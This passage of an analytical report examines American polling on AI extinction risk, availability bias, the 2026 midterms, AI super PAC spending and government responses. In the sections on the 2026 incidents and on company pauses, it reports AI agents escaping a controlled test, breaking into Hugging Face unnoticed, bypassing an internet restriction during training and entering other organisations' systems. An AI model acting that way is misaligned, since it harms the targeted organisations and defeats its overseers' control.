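The table paraphrases the survey questions, and their exact wording matters. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe can agree that AI *could* endanger humankind and deny that it is *likely* to. The 62% and 27% results therefore don't conflict, and perhaps a third of voters think the danger is possible but not likely.

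### Whether people think the danger is real

Most Americans seem to have accepted long before 2026 that AI could be catastrophic. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Government Technology describes a later survey in which 58% feared that AI could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed. This is almost certainly the August 2025 poll of 4,446 adults covered in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), because the other figures Government Technology gives match.

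People can have this fear without opposing AI. In the 2025 survey, 47% said AI was bad for humanity, so at least 11% must have thought AI could risk the future of humankind without calling it bad.

Pollsters can get much larger majorities with leading questions. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The question combines two claims and gives no argument against either. People without a firm opinion also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out.

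In the same survey, 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. Support for federal oversight of AI varied from 59% to 78% across eight questions.

Leading questions probably don't explain why a majority believes in the danger, though. Even if a fifth of the people in the 2025 survey would have agreed with anything, another 38% agreed that AI could risk the future of humankind, while 20% disagreed.

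Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in September how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The headline figure of 73% very or somewhat concerned therefore includes many people who may be only slightly worried. Still, few people dismiss the danger completely, whereas the availability explanation would lead us to expect that many would.

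Polls are less reliable about who worries most. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. An Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September, published by Boston 25 News, found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. The two polls used different questions and different kinds of sample. AP-NORC drew people at random from a panel designed to represent the country, while the AI Policy Institute surveyed people who had volunteered for online panels.

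### What comes to mind without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list three events, in order of probability, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counted answers such as "robots" and "computers" as AI, but did not count "technology". In December 2022, 7% of respondents listed AI. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

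With 300 respondents, the 24% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain the rise from 7%. The 24% itself is less certain, because the observatory recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in studies, and its users may hear more about AI than most Americans do. The observatory also calls its method rough, because some respondents contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously.

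Some readers of the results objected that people may worry about AI but consider three other causes of extinction more likely. The observatory replied that most people find extinction almost absurd, so very few have three other serious candidates in mind. This seems doubtful, because many people could quickly name nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic when asked for three causes. The 24% may therefore leave out a fair number of people who have heard the warnings and find them plausible.

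This survey measures availability almost directly, because it records which dangers come to mind. The share of people who thought of AI more than tripled, but the share who acknowledged the danger when a pollster asked about it stayed at around 60%. If belief depended mainly on how easily the danger came to mind, it should have risen too. The comparison is loose, since the surveys used different samples and the 2023 question was about civilisation, not humankind.

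The gap between the two measures resembles a finding by Lichtenstein and colleagues, whose participants estimated that smallpox killed dozens of people a year because the questionnaire listed it. A voter can sincerely tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and then not think about it again for months. So availability may explain why people seldom think about the danger, even if it doesn't explain whether they believe in it.

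### AI against other issues

A quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction was likely and did name AI. So about 7% of those who expected extinction named AI (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These figures are rough because 2% of the sample is only about 60 people, and rounding could change both percentages. But expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to make people hardly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

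These voters said extinction was likely, so neither disbelief nor a habit of ignoring tiny probabilities can explain their response. Either may apply to many of the other 73%.

Fewer people treat AI as a priority when they have to choose among issues. In Pew's survey, people rated each issue separately and could call all 16 very important. AI came eleventh, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and ahead of environment and climate policy (41%). In The Argument's poll, people could name only two issues, and 6% named AI. When Reuters and Ipsos asked registered voters in August for the single most important factor in their vote, 47% chose the cost of living, according to Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026).

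People rate AI as much more important when a question asks about it alone. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported on 28 May that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The Argument began its survey the next day. Coleman and colleagues had found the same pattern for extinction in general. Most people called preventing it society's very highest priority until they had to rank it against healthcare and poverty.

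Even Pew's 44% may be a poor measure of concern about catastrophe, because a voter who calls AI very important may be thinking about her job, her children's schoolwork or a data centre near her home.

The AP-NORC poll is more useful for testing scope insensitivity because it covered several aspects of AI. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The similar results could mean that people hardly distinguish between losing many jobs and losing control of AI. But someone who thought losing control was a thousand times worse might also rate both "extremely important", the highest answer available. A pollster could learn more by asking which of the two protections people would give up if they had to choose.

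### Reasons to put nearer harms first

Many people have good reasons to worry more about work than about extinction. In the October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% saw illegal immigration as one. In June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

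Suppose a worker has a 10% chance of losing her job next year, which would cost her $50,000. Her expected loss is $5,000. If we value a life at $10 million, as Jones does, a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying is also worth $5,000. If she thinks her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe next year is lower than 1 in 2,000, she can reasonably worry more about her job, at least if she considers only herself. Many people's estimates are probably near or below this threshold. The median American in one of Coleman's samples put the chance of extinction from all causes at 5% this century, which is about 1 in 1,400 a year if the risk is constant.

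This defence doesn't work for someone who thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone this century. An even chance by 2100 means a risk of about 0.9% a year, and removing that risk for one year would be worth over $90,000 to her. She could still give the danger low priority if she expects it to come after her death or thinks nothing can prevent it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern about AI was losing his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

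Some of the people who tell pollsters that extinction is likely may also not fully believe it, since answering takes a few seconds and they don't have to act on what they say. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Jain adds that before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, polls on abortion gave little sign of how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans.

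Even people who are terrified of AI may give it little weight when they vote if they see no difference between the candidates on it. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. This lack of a perceived difference could explain some of AI's low rating in Pew's survey, which was specifically about the vote.

### The incidents of 2026

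In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help, entered real companies' computers without permission. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't authorised the break-in, and neither company noticed it at first. Nobody died. Before these incidents, people who warned about a loss of control mostly had to rely on theory, laboratory tests and films.

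In October, 62% of voters said AI could endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters. If belief depends on examples, that share should have risen. With samples of this size, random error could hide a change of up to about 3 points, but not a large shift.

Answers to other questions have also changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But a 3-point rise in a poll of 1,277 people could easily be due to chance.

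In the September poll, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned that month over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The comparison with August 2025 therefore covers the effects of both the warnings and the break-ins, which together barely changed people's answers.

Opinion did change on another Reuters/Ipsos question. The share who said the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. The United States was at war with Iran for part of that time, which may have made military uses of AI easier to picture.

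Opinion about data centres has moved even faster. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Views of AI in general held steady. Most people can imagine living beside a noisy building that might raise their electricity bill. In Ipsos's September survey, people who worried about data centres mostly mentioned water supplies, the electrical grid and utility bills.

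The lack of change after the break-ins counts against a simple version of the availability explanation, but a yes-or-no question can miss changes in how likely people think the danger is. If everyone who already thought AI could endanger humankind had raised their estimate from 2% to 10%, the result would still be 62%. To detect such a change, pollsters would need to ask the same people for a probability before and after an incident. The rise in the observatory's surveys doesn't settle this either. It could have had many causes, because the observatory ran no surveys between April 2024 and its latest one.

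People may also have drawn opposite conclusions from the incidents, as often happens after near misses. Some may have seen that agents escaped a test and concluded that nobody can control them. Others may have seen that people discovered the break-in and no disaster followed, and become less worried. If the two groups were about the same size, average opinion would hardly change even though the incidents had affected many people's views.

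The break-ins also don't seem to have made AI acting on its own the public's main worry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a September survey, although most respondents did worry that AI would act on its own to harm people. Everyone can remember people using technology to hurt others, so availability might explain the order. But the order is also reasonable, since people have done this throughout history and no AI system has yet killed large numbers of people on its own initiative.

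### Messages about extinction and about jobs

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

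They suggest that talk of extinction fails because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly something that keeps doubling will grow, and find it hard to care about things with no connection to their own lives. The evidence for the first reason is weak. It comes from terror management theory, which holds that people defend their existing beliefs more strongly when they think about death. In 2022, a large replication project by Klein and colleagues failed to reproduce a classic result of the theory. Avoidance also fits poorly with a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans said they were concerned about human survival, though people may admit a fear and still not want to read a leaflet about it.

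Underestimating growth is a better candidate, because it could make people think a catastrophe is decades away. Students in a study by Tversky and Kahneman made this type of mistake when they underestimated the product of the numbers from one to eight. Someone who thinks AI will improve slowly can believe the warnings without thinking they are urgent.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after famous researchers signed public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide that his family linked to a chatbot. These search trends fit the availability explanation better than the polls do, because attention rose after a real death that parents could easily imagine happening in their own family. But a search is only evidence of curiosity, which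 may have little effect on what people want the government to do.

The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a difficulty for this account, because it reportedly influenced both public opinion and policy even though no full-scale nuclear war had ever happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki and that many remembered the Second World War. They worry that films about AI instead make a takeover look like fantasy. If they are right, stories influence people most when they remind them of something real. However, they offered this explanation after the fact, and their message test didn't compare films.

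Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for messages that would mobilise the public, so the weak response to extinction in their result about jobs and children doesn't mean people rejected the claim. A person may agree that AI could kill everyone but feel that signing a petition won't help. A campaign about jobs also risks leading only to laws about jobs, such as retraining schemes, which would help people who lose their work but wouldn't make it easier to control an AI system. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for broader rules, but whether it does would depend on what the campaign asked for.

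Some critics have the opposite worry, that warnings about extinction distract people from harms such as bias and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) by showing people in Britain and the United States news headlines about different AI risks. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured concern, and people can become more concerned about several dangers at once. The warnings might still compete with present harms for front-page space and parliamentary time, which are more limited.

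Longer arguments can change some people's minds, at least in a willing audience. Nate Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In March 2026 he spoke about it at Harvard for 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with a moderator, Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of surveys that Soares and Kestin gave the audience. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after.

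Most of the audience (61%) didn't change their answers. The event had the largest effect on the 15 people who had previously heard little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This group is far too small to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade, but the result is what we would expect if experts had already heard the arguments.

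Only 89 of the about 180 people in this self-selected audience completed both surveys. They had just listened to Soares and may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. Their situation was very different from that of a stranger scrolling past a message about extinction, so this result doesn't contradict the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

The event was an even weaker test of how much priority people give AI risk. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and 96% agreed afterwards, but nobody had to say what they would spend less on.

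### Experts and the public

Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. The evidence on AI is mixed, partly because researchers have seldom asked both groups the same question.

The typical AI researcher seems to consider an AI catastrophe at least as likely as the typical member of the public does. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment from AI at 10%. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction from any cause this century, and the median estimates were 5% in one study and 12% in another. Respondents' estimates for AI alone could be no higher than these. This gives Wiener some support, though the researchers' question had no deadline and also covered disempowerment, both of which would raise their answers.

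However, the most worried group makes up about the same share of the public as of researchers. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. Only 26% of the researchers put the chance at 25% or more, so even fewer can have thought it more likely than not. Some voters may have used "likely" loosely, but their question was about extinction alone.

Researchers and the public also give similar answers about slowing AI development. More than half of the researchers in the survey that Sandle reported wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

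Education alone doesn't seem to make people more worried. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. The surveys were a year apart and the students are an unusual group, but the difference is the opposite of the one Wiener predicted for experts.

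Experts and the public may be fairly close on AI because the public has heard much of the experts' reasoning, which researchers and company heads have repeated in the news since 2023. Experts on asteroid impacts rarely get that much coverage. Wiener may still be right about dangers that hardly anyone outside the field discusses. On AI, experts and the public may differ more in how often they think about the danger, since a safety researcher works on it every day and about three-quarters of the observatory's respondents didn't list it at all.

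## Do elections and organised interests lead to neglect of AI warnings?

The political explanations for neglect are that politicians who fund prevention leave office before anyone benefits, and that nobody lobbies for victims who don't exist yet. Neither fits AI well. Some people expect a catastrophe within a few years, when today's politicians may still be in office, and in 2026 two rival groups spent over $100 million on American elections to influence how the government regulates AI.

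### Forecasts and terms of office

How much short terms of office matter depends on when people expect the harm. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Many forecasters expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century at all. The institute used a demanding definition, AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

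| Forecast or target | Date | Who would still be serving the term they hold in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | The president and all of Congress |
| The bad ending of *AI 2027* | 2030 | About two-thirds of the Senate |
| Artificial general intelligence, according to the institute's median expert | 2050 | Nobody |

These dates mark different things, and a catastrophe could come years after AI reaches any of these levels, or never. But they show how much the electoral problem can vary. Suppose a member of the House of Representatives thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. If that chance is spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, the chance of a catastrophe during her two-year term is 5%. If it is spread evenly over the 40 years to 2066, the chance is 0.5%.

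Even when a catastrophe is expected soon, preventing it gains a politician little support. Voters can punish a leader for a disaster only if enough of them survive it, so a politician who cares only about re-election has more reason to fear an AI system that shuts down a few hospitals than one that kills everyone. Voters also may not reward her for successful prevention, since Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term.

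An early date also leaves less time to act. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If Congress passed a similar law on its first day in January 2027 with the same delay, the law would take effect in summer 2028, after OpenAI's target date.

If AI advances sooner, its hoped-for benefits come sooner too. A politician who thinks AI will transform the economy by 2030 may expect growth and new medicines before her next campaign, and be reluctant to delay them. One who expects this around 2050 has less to gain from prevention during her term, but prevention would also delay fewer benefits in that time.

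Some of the state legislators behind AI laws fit the theory badly. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law, both held seats with two-year terms. Colorado's law is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, but the RAISE Act deals with catastrophic harm. Both men then ran for Congress, as did Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on advanced AI. Their records gave them something to campaign on and attracted a wealthy backer. A politician can apparently benefit from a preventive law before it has prevented anything, if it helps her seek higher office.

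### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes part of their success to anger over AI data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI systems. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) had described candidates of both parties backing away from projects their leaders had long encouraged. By then, New York had become the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

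Local ballots gave the most lopsided results. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures to restrict data centres in ten states, of which the industry's side won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) puts the industry's wins at two, and NDTV Profit (2026) mentions 43 cities that voted for restrictions. The exact count is uncertain, but the industry clearly lost nearly everywhere.

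Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures, according to The Free Press Journal. The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes, so not all would stop construction. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project, so their success rate probably overstates the support they would get in an average town.

But opposition extended well beyond Ohio. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters nationally opposed having a data centre in their community. Most Republicans did too, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

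In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. But when NBC asked voters in October to name the most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres. The results are compatible because a voter can consider many issues major but choose only one as the most important. Coleman and colleagues had found a similar gap in answers about extinction.

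The Democrats' victory also had more obvious causes. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, driven partly by frustration with the economy. The Free Press Journal quotes an investment analyst who thought it looked more like a referendum on AI. CBS's interpretation seems better supported, since it interviewed thousands of voters, and most thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that he was wrong to take military action against Iran.

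Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, candidates in difficult districts may have been more willing to campaign on the issue. Either explanation would account for the pattern even if the message did not put voters off.

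### How many votes turned on catastrophe

Voters may oppose data centres for reasons other than the risk of human extinction. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that political candidates' online posts about data centres became much more negative between 2024 and 2026, with complaints about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs. Reason also reports that electricity prices are voters' main concern.

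The measures also suggest local motives. Suppose a township in Ohio bans a data centre and the company builds it two counties away. The ban spares residents the noise and the risk of a dry well, but it does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, because the company will train the same AI system in the other building. It may also do little for residents' electricity bills if both counties use the same grid.

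But few Americans had any other chance to vote directly on AI. Someone alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face might have voted against a data centre because they had no other way to protest. NBC's exit poll can't be used to identify such voters because it covered AI and data centres together.

Many voters believed in the danger. Common Dreams (2026) reports an October poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. In each state, 60% to 65% agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, as did a majority of Republicans. One of the two organisations behind the poll, Guardrails Action, campaigns for strong AI rules, but the results are close to the 62% in the national Reuters/Ipsos poll that month.

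Campaigns made little use of this belief. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two main groups spending money to influence AI policy largely avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements, presumably because they thought other subjects would win more votes. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, did call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But when he described AI as the most important issue of the election, he tied it to jobs and the cost of living. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, complained that "tech titans" were building bunkers while warning that their own products could cause extinction.

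A few voters can still matter if they care enough about an issue. In The Argument's poll, about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI was likely and named AI as one of their top two issues. Suppose these voters would normally split evenly between the parties, but three-quarters of them back one candidate because of her position on AI. Her lead would grow by one percentage point, enough to decide a very close race. The real effect is probably smaller, because many of these voters will already firmly prefer one party.

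### Campaign money on both sides

In the 2026 elections, the side that wanted stricter AI safety rules spent more than the side that opposed them, although Olson's theory suggests that most of the money would come from companies that oppose such rules.

Both sides worked through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit, which got Public First's total from the group itself, and from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

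| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger safeguards | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
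| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $15 million for him | Over $8 million against him |

The writer Molly White, who tracks AI super PACs, puts their spending on House and Senate races at $79 million, well below the combined total in the table. Perhaps the groups counted spending that she left out. Elon Musk spent far more than either figure on the elections, over $445 million.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats. If it had backed 48 candidates who each had an 85% chance of winning, we would expect about 41 to win even if its money had no effect.

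Campaign spending was less successful in some of the hardest races. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost his Democratic primary in New York. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a vote against it.

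*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's finding that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. This spending makes more sense if the networks mainly wanted access to future members of Congress, though it may not win them much loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

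Leading the Future also lost some of its support by beating Bores. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Company staff applied some of the pressure that Olson would expect from an organised group of victims.

AI safety therefore has an organised constituency, but an unusual one, because much of its money comes from Anthropic, which would have to obey the rules the constituency wants. People who live near a proposed data centre are a more ordinary constituency. They know they would be affected, often know each other, and can name what they stand to lose. But most of what they want, such as a smaller building or cheaper electricity, would do nothing to keep AI under human control. If Anthropic withdrew its money, the residents would still campaign, but probably not for safety tests.

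### Why AI companies warn about AI

Leading AI companies have done almost the opposite of what Olson's theory would lead us to expect from an industry facing regulation. Tobacco companies fit the theory better, since they spent decades disputing the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer.

In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, which it could do alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

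Companies also stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September an agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during training, and OpenAI said it would pause most other work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

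These pauses cost money, so the warnings are more than talk. But the pauses followed particular failures. A chemical plant can close to fix a leak without intending to make fewer chemicals. Similarly, a company that pauses to repair its security hasn't shown that it would slow down because advanced AI is dangerous in general.

Anthropic had moved the other way on that question. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Only one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted this condition, at most one would pause, and none would in a close race.

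Competition can make even a sincere company act this way. Suppose two equally advanced companies both believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If both slow down, the chance falls to 5%. If only one does, it falls to 9%, because the other carries on. A company that slows down alone achieves a fifth of the reduction in risk and may lose its customers. Its managers might also think that their rival is less careful and that letting it take the lead could increase the danger.

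A less charitable view is that the warnings serve the companies' interests. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may appeal to investors. Large companies can also afford to comply with safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. On this view, Anthropic supports Public First because it expects to benefit commercially.

These motives are hard to separate because a sincere company and a cynical one might both ask for regulation. A sacrifice that can't be recovered is better evidence of sincerity. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September over fears of extinction, left before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. That suggests he was sincere, though it is little evidence of what his former managers believe. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. It called for mandatory national rules in September, but its president had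 already given $25 million to a group that wants light regulation.

If competition is the main obstacle, companies that sincerely believe their warnings should favour a binding rule that applies to every company, since it would remove the penalty for slowing down. A company that warned about extinction and then lobbied against such a rule would need a good reason, such as that the rule was badly drafted or didn't cover foreign rivals.

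Warnings from companies may also be easier for the public to dismiss. In the Common Dreams poll, about three-quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' super PACs. People who distrust the companies this much may treat their warnings as advertising. But they could also reason that Amodei and Altman stand to lose billions of dollars by frightening people, and so take the warnings more seriously.

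### What governments did

The American government responded quickly to the incidents of 2026, but mostly without new legal requirements. On 29 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

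Lawmakers passed several binding rules before the incidents. California passed Wiener's law in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

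This order of events counts against the theory that governments need victims before they act. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels made rules for catastrophic AI risks when no such catastrophe had happened, and before AI agents had broken into any of these companies. But the rules are modest. They mostly require companies to plan, test and report, so a developer can comply and still build a more powerful system every few months.

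A federal bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers if he vetoes it. Ten days after the election, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed AI regulation but will have to produce something lighter to avoid a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point about the 60 votes.

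These hurdles favour organised interests that want to block a law. NDTV Profit notes that opponents can stop or weaken a bill far more easily than supporters can pass it. A bill with a 60% chance at each of three independent stages has only about a 22% chance overall. A group that wants no law can therefore lose many elections and still get its way if it keeps 41 friendly senators or a friendly president.

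According to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. Congress almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on state AI rules. Trump then issued an order against state rules, which was a priority for the industry. This supports the theory about organised interests better than anything in the midterms does, because a few companies got what they wanted from one official while most voters and most of Congress preferred something else.

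### Attention, China and disagreement

American officials have almost certainly heard the warnings. Trump signed the accord, and after his September summit with Xi Jinping the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council. Low attention better describes voters, most of whom believe in the danger but rank other issues above it. Their low attention matters because politicians lose few votes by doing nothing about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't explain why a politician who already wants to act would choose a voluntary agreement.

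Rivalry with China could explain why the US government won't slow AI down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A country that fears falling behind faces the same problem as a company considering a pause on its own, and Barrett's laboratory games suggest that naming and shaming wouldn't be enough to solve it.

But fear of China is a poor reason to leave the accord voluntary. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a compulsory audit delays each new model by two weeks. The audit would use up about a thirteenth of the lead. The six companies have already agreed to outside auditors, so if they keep their word, a law requiring the same thing would hardly delay them. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, passed its own law despite the same competition.

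Disagreement explains this part better. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Many people who accept that AI could be dangerous also disagree about who should make the rules. If 70 senators wanted binding safety tests, half of them might vote only for a law that overrides state rules, and the other half only for one that leaves state rules alone. Each version would get 35 votes and fail, even though all 70 senators took the danger seriously.

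The new Congress could distinguish between these explanations by passing a bill that only turned the accord into law. Voters' indifference wouldn't give Trump a reason to veto it. Neither would competition with China, because the bill would require American companies to do only what they had already promised. If he vetoed it, the most likely reasons would be that he objects to regulation itself or that some of the companies never wanted their promises to be binding.
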